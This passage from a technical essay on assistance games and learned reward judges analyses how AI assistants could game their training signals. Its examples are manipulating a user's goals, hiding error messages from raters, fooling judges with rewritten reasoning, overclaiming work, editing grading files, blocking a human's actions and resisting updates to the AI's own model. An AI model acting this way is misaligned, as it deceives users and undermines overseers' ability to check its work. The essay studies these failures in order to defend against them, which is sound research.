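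An assistant can also influence people in ways that improve its evidence. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that steers people towards situations where their next action is most revealing. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so the robot tries to bring about an earlier point at which the two recipes require different actions. It scores a situation by how much the predicted actions differ between goals, summed over all pairs of goals:

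$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

If $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the original block choice scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. After the removal it scores 0, because people with either goal do the same thing. Ghose and colleagues' robot changes the situation but leaves the choice to the person, and its likelihood accounts for the new situation. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods.

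### Manipulation that looks like a goal

Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent that learns from a human while acting can manipulate its own learning by manipulating the human. For an assistance game, the difficult case is an action $m$ that changes what the person pursues, such as giving them a drug or showing them very effective propaganda. The person works towards goal θ without $m$ and towards a different goal, θ′, after it.

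This person may want θ throughout, in which case $m$ overrides their goal and their later behaviour reveals nothing about it. Or they may always have wanted θ′ if $m$ happens and θ otherwise. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can distinguish them.

Under the second description, the assistant can choose the person's goal without breaking any rule of probability. Its belief about the conditional goal stays the same whatever it does, so conservation of expected evidence holds. But if it can achieve 10 under θ′ and only 4 under θ, its best plan is to begin with $m$.

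The original definition of the game seems to exclude conditional goals, because the reward depends only on the current state and actions, not on whether $m$ happened earlier. Conditional goals become possible if the state records $m$ or if the reward covers a whole conversation. The result also depends on how the designer scales the rewards. Dividing all the rewards for θ′ by ten would not change the person's best actions, but the assistant could then achieve a reward of only 1 under θ′ and would leave the person alone. The designer could forbid $m$, but a designer who could list every manipulative action would already have solved most of the problem.

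None of this applies to an assistant with the right set of goals and the right account of how people act on them. That assistant would know that $m$ overrides what the person wants, and would gain nothing from $m$. The desirable properties of assistance games hold for this well-specified assistant. But nobody knows how to specify either component for real people, so the theory describes what a good assistant would do without explaining how to build one.

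It is unclear how much error in the human model is tolerable. A slightly wrong model could lead to a slightly wrong goal, and a very capable system might do great harm in pursuing it. But some conclusions should hold despite large errors. For example, people give overwhelming evidence that they don't want to be killed, and an assistant would need a badly wrong human model to miss it. An assistant that also learns from what people say has more chances to notice a mistake, as long as it hasn't influenced what they say too.

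### AssistanceZero's eight human models

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses in the Minecraft game. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The researchers then built eight human models:

- Two learned by reinforcement learning to build a visible house, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version approximates a Boltzmann-rational person.
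- Three learned to imitate the recorded players, using the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both.
- Three combined one of these imitation models with search, a method called piKL. They look for actions that earn reward but stay close to what a person would do.

The main measure was cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower values are better. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared how fast each model built a house alone.

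| Human model | Cross-entropy, playing alone | Cross-entropy, with assistant | House completed after 5 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
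| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person took. For the PPO model, that probability is about five in a million. This is strong evidence against using a Boltzmann-rational builder as the likelihood. If a model gives a tiny probability to nearly everything a person does, Bayesian updates depend on the ratio of one tiny probability to another, and small errors in either can change the belief a lot.

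The imitation models predict single actions well but build too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulate. Adding search makes the predictions slightly worse but brings the pace close to real people's. Without memory, the best imitation model predicts solo play less well, and its cross-entropy rises from 1.89 to 2.13. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a model with memory can adapt to a player's skill, although their formal definition lets the human's action depend only on the current state and the goal.

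Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each human model and tested it with every other one for 100 episodes. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the PPO and AlphaZero models the worst. The plain imitation models predicted human actions most accurately but did not produce the best assistants, so a good human model also has to make realistic progress. They chose the piKL model that used all the data for their later experiments.

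These comparisons provide little evidence about how people behave once the assistant has influenced them. The only assistant in the recordings was an experienced player who was trying to help, so the data contain no examples of how people respond to obstruction or pressure. The piKL models also plan as if the other player will do nothing. A simulated person can react to a wrong block once it is there, but does not plan for the possibility that the assistant will help, misunderstand or interfere.

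### The inference ceiling

A person can have trouble correcting an assistant even when nobody has interfered with the person's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with an example in which a human and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Under goal 1, both new blocks go at the side, and under goal 2, one goes at the side and one on top. The robot assumes the human acts as if working alone.

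Under goal 1, a perfectly rational human would place the next block at the side. Under goal 2, they could equally well start at the side or on top. If the robot's initial belief in goal 1 is $b$ and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b = 0.2$ this is only 0.33, so the robot still assigns goal 2 a higher probability and puts its block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot infers goal 2 and puts its block at the side. Either way, they complete the shape for goal 2. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no action by a human with goal 1 achieves that goal, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help.

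Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a "pragmatic" robot, which assumes that the human takes the robot's reaction into account. Such a human would place a block at the side only under goal 1, because starting on top works slightly better under goal 2. In the limit of perfect rationality, a robot that sees a side placement can therefore be certain that the human has goal 1.

The human's incentive to send this signal can be very small. Suppose the task is worth 2, $b = 0.1$, and the human expects the robot to make Boltzmann-style errors. A human with goal 1 gains about 0.68 by placing the block at the side rather than on top if the robot's rationality parameter is 1, but only about 0.004 if it is 5. People won't calculate such differences, though they might arrive at the same convention by intuition.

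Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even if the human model is inaccurate, because they respond more strongly to what people do. This stronger response also makes evidence the robot has influenced more harmful. If the robot had blocked the space on top, the human would have to build at the side under either goal. A literal robot that ignored the blockage would raise its belief in goal 1 from 10% to 18%, while a pragmatic robot that ignored it would become almost certain of goal 1.

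### Language models as simulated users

For conversations, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to play a person with a given task, possibly after further training on real chats. Most developers of simulated users rely on prompting alone. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to produce the user's side of real conversations from a general description of the user's intent. They tested it on conversations from a separate dataset using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real user messages better. UserLM-8b scored 7.4, and the best prompted assistant model they measured scored 20.8.

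One of their tests measures how easily an assistant can steer a simulated user. The user asks a question, and the assistant says that it doesn't know and suggests a different topic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, kept to its original intent 71% of the time when prompted to play the user, and UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time. Naous and colleagues count the higher figure as better, but they didn't measure how often real people give in. How much an assistant should infer from a user's agreement depends on that rate. If real users are easier to lead than the simulated ones, an assistant trained on the simulation will treat their agreement as stronger evidence than it is, as with the removed blocks.

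Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared the two directly. He took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had language models write the user's next message. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right:

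| After the assistant endorses the user's position | Real users who push back | Simulated users who push back |
|---|---|---|
| Position judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Position judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Suppose an assistant is 50% sure that the position it endorsed is correct, and the user doesn't object. With the simulator's rates, its belief should rise to 67%, because a simulated user would often have objected to a mistake. With the real rates, it should rise only to 51%. An assistant trained with this simulator would therefore treat ordinary politeness as confirmation. This example concerns a belief about a fact, but a belief about a goal could go wrong in the same way. The exact rates are uncertain because language models judged correctness, and two of them agreed only moderately.

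Other simulators make different errors. One based on Claude Opus 5.5 did push back more after challenges than after endorsements, but about twice as often as real users in both cases. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration. Simulators can also drift from their assigned goal, and *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) points out that the simulator's mistakes then look like the assistant's. In an assistance game, such drift would also pair the wrong θ with the behaviour the assistant learns from.

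These differences affect the assistants that people use. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model with several simulated users. As in an assistance game, the simulated user knew the intent and the assistant did not. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a prompted role-player won 51% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages won 58%.

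Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft. Assistants trained with role-players did much worse when paired with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also worked well with role-players. This kind of test can reveal that an assistant has adapted too closely to one human model, but it can't detect an error that all the models share.

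Huang suggests experiments that randomly vary whether the assistant agrees with real participants and whether it is right. If researchers also assigned each participant a goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their blueprints, they could measure how people with known goals respond to an assistant's influence.

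## Scoring outcomes: from a known reward formula to a learned judge

An assistant with an accurate human model and a correct belief about θ still needs a way to tell how well an outcome serves that goal. In the Minecraft game, the simulator uses a formula, the edit distance, which it computes from the actual blocks, so the assistant can raise its score only by getting the right blocks into the right cells.

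There is no such formula for a good travel plan or a clear explanation. For tasks like these, developers replace $R$ with a judge, a learned model that scores an outcome against a stated goal. A judge can't take the state of the world as its input. It reads evidence about that state, such as a transcript, a log or a screenshot, so the score has the form

$$\hat R = J(e;\theta), \qquad e = e(s, a_R).$$

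The evidence $e$ depends on the state $s$ and on what the assistant did to record or present it. This gives the assistant two ways to raise the score:

$$A \to S \to e \to \hat R \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \to e \to \hat R.$$

Unlike the first path, the second improves the evidence without improving the outcome. The assistant still can't change θ, but the second path doesn't require changing it, so the assistant can take that path even when it is completely certain about the goal.

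This path is also hard to inspect. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a designer can run a reward function on any input to see what it returns. It is much harder to find out what input the function would receive in a given state of the world.

### Raters who know the goal but not the outcome

The problem appears in a simple form in RLHF, because human raters already know what they want. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an assistant when raters see only part of the outcome. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that nobody sees them. Raters dislike runs with visible errors. If they see no error, they can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors.

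In their model, a rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened and rates a run by its expected worth under that belief. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true worth of a sequence of states $\vec s$, and $O(\vec s)$ what the rater sees of it. Standard RLHF then learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s').$$

Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failed one is worth nothing, and half of all installations fail. An assistant that shows all its output gets a rating of 10 or 0, averaging 5. If raters take silence to mean an 80% chance of success, an assistant that suppresses all output gets 8 every time, although its installations are still worth 5 on average.

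Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the assistant makes raters overestimate its work more than a reference policy would, and gets at least as high a rating. In overjustification, it makes raters underestimate its work less, but does worse work as a result, for example by cluttering the output with unneeded logs. They prove that if what raters see is a fixed function of the state, any policy that RLHF favours over a truly better one shows at least one of these failures.

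The ratings would be correct on average if raters were ideal Bayesian reasoners who knew exactly how the assistant behaves. In the example, they would know that the assistant suppresses everything, so they would rate its silence at 5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is no more realistic for a judge whose assumptions stay fixed while training changes the assistant.

An assistance game can handle partial observation better because the assistant can account for what the rater could see when it models how likely a rating is. Lang and colleagues show that modelling the rater's beliefs in this way sometimes recovers the true worth of every outcome, but in other cases leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback resolves. This advantage doesn't apply if a developer uses a judge's score in place of $R$, because the assistant then maximises the score instead of interpreting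 it.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

One recent system, REVOIR, contains such a judge. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduced it in September 2026 as a way for a language model to decide between asking a question and acting on an ambiguous request. The setting is a conversational assistance game. Its state combines the outside world with the conversation so far, and each player can send messages or take other actions. The shared reward is

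$$R = G(s,\theta) - C(a_H, a_R).$$

$G$ is how much the final result is worth to a user with intent θ. $C$ is a known cost for the user's effort in reading and writing messages.

REVOIR needs no training for the task. At each turn it prompts a language model to do the following:

1. Propose a handful of hypotheses about what the user means, each in ordinary language.
2. Score from 0 to 10 how well each hypothesis fits the conversation, and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
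3. Draft an answer or a plan, and score it against every hypothesis.
4. Propose several questions, simulate the reply that a user with each intent would give, and repeat the scoring with the updated weights.
5. Ask the best question if its expected value, after costs, is higher than the value of acting now.

The scores in the third step come from an internal judge $\hat G$, because the true goal reward is not available to the assistant. The expected reward of an action $a$ is

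$$\bar G(a) = \sum_n w_n\, \hat G(a, \theta_n).$$

One of the test questions is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Suppose the assistant gives a weight of 0.6 to the user meaning the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, and 0.4 to the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. An answer that names only Gwenn might score 0.9 if the user means the 1947 film and 0.1 if they mean the remake, for an expected reward of 0.58. If the assistant asks which film the user means and then answers, it scores 0.9 either way. It should therefore ask if the inconvenience to the user lowers the reward by less than 0.32.

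The weights only approximate Bayes' rule. The model rates in words how well each hypothesis fits, because the probabilities that language models assign to text can change with typos and length. Weights produced this way are not guaranteed to obey conservation of expected evidence, so REVOIR can also have the problems of a learned belief.

### What REVOIR's results measure

The main test is ADAPT, a simulated household where the assistant prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. A program checks the final scene against each person's true preferences, so these results don't depend on a language model's judgement. Some versions of REVOIR had the preference profiles of 12 people in their prompt. The "familiar" column covers those people, so the "new" column is the fairer test.

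| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Told the true preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

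With example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Even an assistant that knew θ, and therefore every preference, failed to satisfy about a third of them (last row), presumably because the underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B, is a weak planner.

REVOIR can't run the checking program while it decides whether to ask. Instead, the same language model writes a plan, predicts the final scene and marks each preference as satisfied, violated or irrelevant in that scene. An error in the predicted scene therefore carries into the marks.

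The other test, on ambiguous factual questions, uses a language-model judge for the final score too. This judge compares the answer with a reference answer that fits the user's true intent. The internal judge uses similar criteria but has no reference answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge. In these tests, the internal judge is also the model that wrote the answers. If that model is wrong about whether an actor appeared in a film, it may both give the false answer and approve it.

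The benchmark's judge also has weaknesses. It gave the reference answers 0.995 out of 1 when they were submitted word for word, but only 0.619 when Llama-3.1-8B saw them and reworded them. Answering directly, without seeing the reference or asking questions, scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions, and a simpler prompted agent scored 0.541 with nearly four. The differences between methods are much smaller than the drop from rewording, though some of that drop may come from details lost in the rewording.

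People's preferences between two answers matched the judge's ranking in 41 of 57 pairs (72%), excluding the 39 pairs they considered equally good.

The judge also failed to penalise answers that cover every interpretation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered the Santa question with a list of actors from four productions. With some reasoning enabled, its direct answers outscored all the methods that asked questions. This is gaming in the sense used for the boat race, because the list doesn't falsify the judge's evidence. Such answers also weaken the incentive to learn θ. If a list scores 0.85 under both hypotheses, asking which film the user means raises the score by only 0.05, and even a small penalty for asking may make the question not worthwhile.

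### The best of sixteen answers

REVOIR's definition lets the assistant draft $K$ candidate actions and choose the one with the highest score (best-of-K). In the reported experiments, the assistant used best-of-K only for questions and drafted a single answer or plan. The judge could influence whether the assistant answered, but didn't choose between answers. If the judge did choose between them, its random errors would inflate the winning score, as with the 100 nudges in the tower example.

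Suppose an assistant drafts 16 answers. Their true quality varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the chosen answer has an expected score of

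$$1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.5.$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in the scores, so each accounts for half of the winning score. The chosen answer's true quality is only about 1.25.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this effect in systems that test changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. If a share $h^2$ of the variance in the scores comes from true quality, selection overstates the winner by an average of

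$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Here this gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 1.25. The table shows other cases with the same spread of true quality.

| Answers drafted | Standard deviation of judge's error | Average score of chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
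| 16 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Selection still helps in every row, since a random answer would be worth 0. The harm comes when the assistant compares the inflated score with another option. If handing the decision back to the user is reliably worth 2, the assistant will usually prefer its own answer, scored at 2.5, even though the user would be better off deciding.

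Filtering by score can make the bias worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a harmful change with a true effect of −1 and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement is correct on average, but if a system accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the average error among accepted changes is about 1.53, so the harmful change appears beneficial.

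A second judge with independent errors would correct the estimate, giving the chosen answer about 1.25 on average. In this example, a developer who knows the size of the errors can get the same average by halving every score. Neither method removes an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

### When overestimation becomes tampering

In the best-of-16 example, the assistant overestimates its answer but doesn't tamper, because the errors were there before it chose and its choice doesn't change the information the judge receives. Adding a seventeenth option that hides a failed step would turn the example into tampering. This option has a true quality of −2, but the judge scores it at 3 because the failure is hidden. That score beats all sixteen ordinary answers about 76% of the time, so the assistant will usually choose this option.

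The assistant uses the same selection rule as before and needs no concept of deception, but its own action now causes the judge's error by breaking the link between the facts and the evidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes exploiting a judge's blind spots from altering the tests, logs or observation channels through which oversight works.

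Some cases fall between the two. A false sentence in a reply, such as a claim that all tests passed, is both part of the product the user asked for and part of the judge's evidence. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, it counts as input tampering if the designer relied on such sentences to be true.

### Telling the judge the hidden task

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which the judge reads the task description, which the assistant never sees. They argue that if the judge is about as capable as the assistant, an assistant that merely fooled the simulated user would still get a low score.

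Their argument requires the judge to notice what the user missed. Knowing the task doesn't ensure this, because the user knows the task too. In their proposal, the state consists of the messages so far, so the judge and the user also have the same evidence. If the assistant says it has booked a hotel, neither can tell from the messages alone whether the booking exists.

Compared with asking the user for a rating, the proposal removes some incentives to manipulate the user. The assistant can't raise its score by talking the user into an easier task, because the task description stays fixed. Flattering the user into a generous mood doesn't help either, because the judge gives the score. The judge also doesn't accept work out of politeness or fatigue, and it may read more carefully than the user. But the proposal doesn't address false claims that the judge has no way to check.

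*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests fairly directly how much it helps to tell a judge the task. Five language models had to distinguish agents that had succeeded from agents that had failed but appeared to have succeeded. They were scored by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a judge ranks a random success above a random false success. Random guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.640. When it was given the full true task specification, which was more than the agent had, it scored 0.632.

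The judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of actions as signs of success, whether or not the agent had made the change the user needed. The models in these results date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that the judges' mistakes did not come from ignorance of the goal.

### What the judge gets to see

Giving a judge better evidence can make a large difference. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each of 300 copies of correct runs. In 200 of them the final reply stayed the same, as when an agent issues a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often, so it wasn't detecting the faults.

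Mohammadi then showed the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. However, of the four false promises he had added to the reply, it flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. Seeing the steps helped the judge find faults in them, but something still had to prompt it to compare the reply with them.

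A judge can become less accurate when it sees evidence that the assistant wrote. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the stated reasoning in 800 recorded runs of web agents and left every action and screenshot unchanged. In one run, the agent had to choose March 30 as a check-in date but clicked March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, originally marked the run as a failure, but marked it as a success after the reasoning was changed to say that the system had confirmed March 30.

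Such rewriting raised the rate at which judges accepted failures by up to 90% in relative terms. Invented progress had the largest effect, and a confident tone alone added 5 to 10 percentage points. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini. More resistant judges often rejected more real successes too.

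The researchers wrote these deceptive passages themselves, so the experiment shows that the judges are vulnerable but not that agents exploit them. An assistant might come to do so, however, because it could raise its score by changing only its account of the work. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges can accept very long wrong answers even when given the correct answer.

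One remedy is to give the judge a record that the assistant didn't write. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents claim to have read files that they never opened. A program records which files' contents reached the agent, and the judge compares the agent's report with that record. The judge still has to interpret the report's wording, but the agent can't change the record by describing its work differently. This protection holds only while the agent has no access to the program.

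### Hidden test cases

Laidlaw and colleagues' second proposal, for coding assistants, gives the scorer evidence of this kind. Some of the tests that make up θ would be hidden even from the user, and the final score would come from running the code. An assistant would gain nothing by convincing the user that its program worked if the program failed the hidden tests, so it would have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

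This restores something close to the edit distance, a fixed formula applied to the actual product. The assistant's explanations no longer affect the score. But the tests usually cover only part of what the user wants, so the assistant can score well on them while failing on the rest.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind. Coding agents received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as ordinary use would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The paper uses this gap to measure reward hacking, its term for passing the tests while missing the user's goal.

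*Countdown-Code* (2026) applies a stricter standard, looking for signs of hacking in the code itself, such as values copied from the visible tests. It doesn't treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as evidence of hacking by itself, because an honest programmer can also write code that handles simple cases and breaks on complicated ones. Hacks and honest mistakes both matter to a user, but the stricter standard is more informative about incentives, because an honest mistake doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the score.

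Hidden tests are also less useful if the agent can predict them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists cases in which coding agents reasoned about hidden tests and grading procedures while deciding what to submit, or shaped their code around visible test data. An agent with access to the grading files could even change them.

The two proposals leave different openings:

| What the assistant does | Score from a judge told the task | Score from hidden tests |
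|---|---|---|
| Talks the user into an easier task | No gain | No gain |
| Convinces the user that faulty work is correct | Gains if the judge is convinced too | No gain if the tests expose the fault |
| Claims to have done something that the messages can't confirm | May gain | No gain |
| Neglects something that the user wants but the scorer doesn't check | May gain | May gain |
| Alters the scorer's records or files | Gains if it has access | Gains if it has access |

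Hidden tests give the stronger protection where a program can check the result. They offer little for an essay or a difficult conversation, where a developer would have to rely on a judge.

### Scoring the assistant's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues discuss another remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. The reward function scores what the agent believes about the world, rather than what a camera or a log shows. In the diamond grid, an agent that covers its view with fake diamonds still knows they are fake. Its observations improve, but its belief about the real diamonds doesn't, so it gains no reward.

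The same idea removes the incentive to hide errors in the installation example, because hiding them scores no higher on average than showing them. An assistant that suppresses all output without looking at it still believes half of its installations work, so a score based on its belief is 5. If it reads an error message before hiding it, it believes the installation failed, and the score is 0.

This follows from the same property that protects an exact belief about θ. If $P(s \mid h)$ is the correct belief about the final state after history $h$, then under any policy $\pi$

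$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_s P(s \mid h)\,R(s;\theta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s;\theta)\big].$$

The average belief-based score equals the average true reward, so the agent can't raise one without raising the other. In an assistance game, the assistant would need separate beliefs about what the user wants and what has happened. Everitt and colleagues note that designers of such agents would have to restate the intended task as a function of the agent's belief about the world.

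The main condition is that the scorer reads those beliefs correctly. A neural network represents a belief as a pattern of unlabelled numbers. In a simple example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

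Further training can change the encoding in this way. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to resist updates to its own model of the world. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as though its current model will stay in place. Their result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

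The agent must also be able to find out whether it has completed the task. If no observation ever distinguishes a working installation from a broken one, the agent can't tell which it has produced. If the reward function gives reward only once the agent's belief is clear, the agent would have a reason to gather evidence, for instance by testing the software it installed.

For language-model assistants, the belief is hard to access. A developer could ask the assistant whether the installation worked, but the reply is another message, and scoring replies still rewards the assistant for reporting success. A scorer that reads the network's internal state avoids this only if it can distinguish a belief that the installation worked from, for example, a representation of a log without errors. If it confuses the two, suppressing the output raises the score again. Lang and colleagues suggest using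 an AI system's knowledge to inform human raters, but describe how to do so as an unsolved problem.

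## The training signal: simulated goals, shaped rewards and user feedback

An assistant in the exact game never receives a reward signal, but a neural network assistant needs a numerical signal to train on. Whether training gives the assistant a reason to tamper depends on which number the training algorithm raises and whether the assistant's actions can change that number without improving the outcome.

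### The isolated reward

In the Minecraft game, the number is the return the simulator computes from θ. PPO raises this return directly, while AssistanceZero learns to predict it and uses the prediction in its search. Either way, the learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with an observed reward. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, its actions affect the reward only through the blocks, because no arrow runs from an action to θ or to the program that computes the edit distance.

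This protection comes from keeping the reward program out of the assistant's reach. The assistant's uncertainty about θ adds nothing to it, because an assistant that could see the house would get its rewards from the same program and be just as unable to tamper with them. Uncertainty does give the assistant a reason to watch the human and respond to corrections.

That isolation can fail. Everitt and colleagues mention versions of Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game, and they don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. The Minecraft assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it has few ways to attempt such an exploit. A coding assistant has many more if its programs run on the same machine as the hidden tests.

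The goal labels also have to be correct. If a simulated user drifts from its assigned goal, the assistant learns to pursue that goal instead of the one the user is acting on, even though it hasn't tampered with anything.

After training, a frozen assistant can't raise the simulator's reward by influencing a real user. A developer who continues training on real conversations needs a new reward, which the assistant can usually influence.

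### Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks

A reward can be wrong even when it is perfectly isolated. When PPO failed in the Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. The share of the house it built rose from 2.2% to 3.5%, each with a margin of error of 0.7 points. They warn in a footnote that this change no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting.

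The reason is visible in the sums. Let $r^H_t$ and $r^R_t$ be the rewards for the human's and the assistant's actions at step $t$, and let $d_0$ and $d_T$ be the edit distances at the start and the end. Without discounting, all the rewards together add up to $d_0 - d_T$, so the assistant's own total is

$$\sum_t r^R_t = (d_0 - d_T) - \sum_t r^H_t.$$

An assistant that maximises this total gains from finishing the house, but it also gains from every reduction in the human's contribution.

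Suppose a house needs ten more blocks to be finished. The assistant knows where the eight wall blocks go, and only the human knows where the two decorations go. If they work together, the human places the decorations and three wall blocks while the assistant places the other five. The assistant could instead stand where it stops the human from reaching the site.

| What the assistant does | Human's reward | Assistant's own reward | Shared reward |
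|---|---|---|---|
| Works alongside the human | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Keeps the human out and builds the walls | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Works alongside, but lures the human into breaking three correct blocks and replaces them | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Blocking raises the assistant's own reward from 5 to 8 and leaves the house without its decorations. In the last row, the house gets finished, but the human has wasted three actions. The shared reward removes both incentives because it penalises the missing decorations and offsets the gain from each replaced block with the loss from the human's mistake.

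Neither strategy is reward tampering, since the program still compares the right blocks with the right house. The system is back to ordinary reward optimisation because its reward no longer matches the human's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report any blocking, and there is no sign of it in their figures. The simulated human took about 200 actions with either reward, and the assistant built almost nothing. Switching later to AssistanceZero, while keeping the shared reward, helped far more.

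### Substitutes for θ with real users

Developers who train on real users' conversations have no label for θ, so they need a substitute. If they use a thumbs-up, the reward depends on the user's data, which the arguments for direct learning rule out. The assistant's action then affects the user's reaction, which in turn affects the reward. The table traces this path for the most common substitutes.

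| Label | Can the assistant's actions change it? | How the assistant could gain without serving the user |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a reply | Yes | Make the reply look better than it is |
| Edits that the user keeps | Yes | Write mistakes that are hard to notice or tedious to remove |
| Corrections the user makes later | Yes | Make failures hard to discover or to trace back |
| Goal stated before the assistant acts | No | Mislead whatever judges the outcome |
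| Goal a model infers from the whole conversation | Yes | Talk the user into an easier goal |
| Goal a model infers from the opening message | No | Mislead whatever judges the outcome |

Waiting for later corrections is usually safer than asking for an immediate rating, because it gives the user time to find out that a booking never went through. But the assistant can still influence whether the user finds out.

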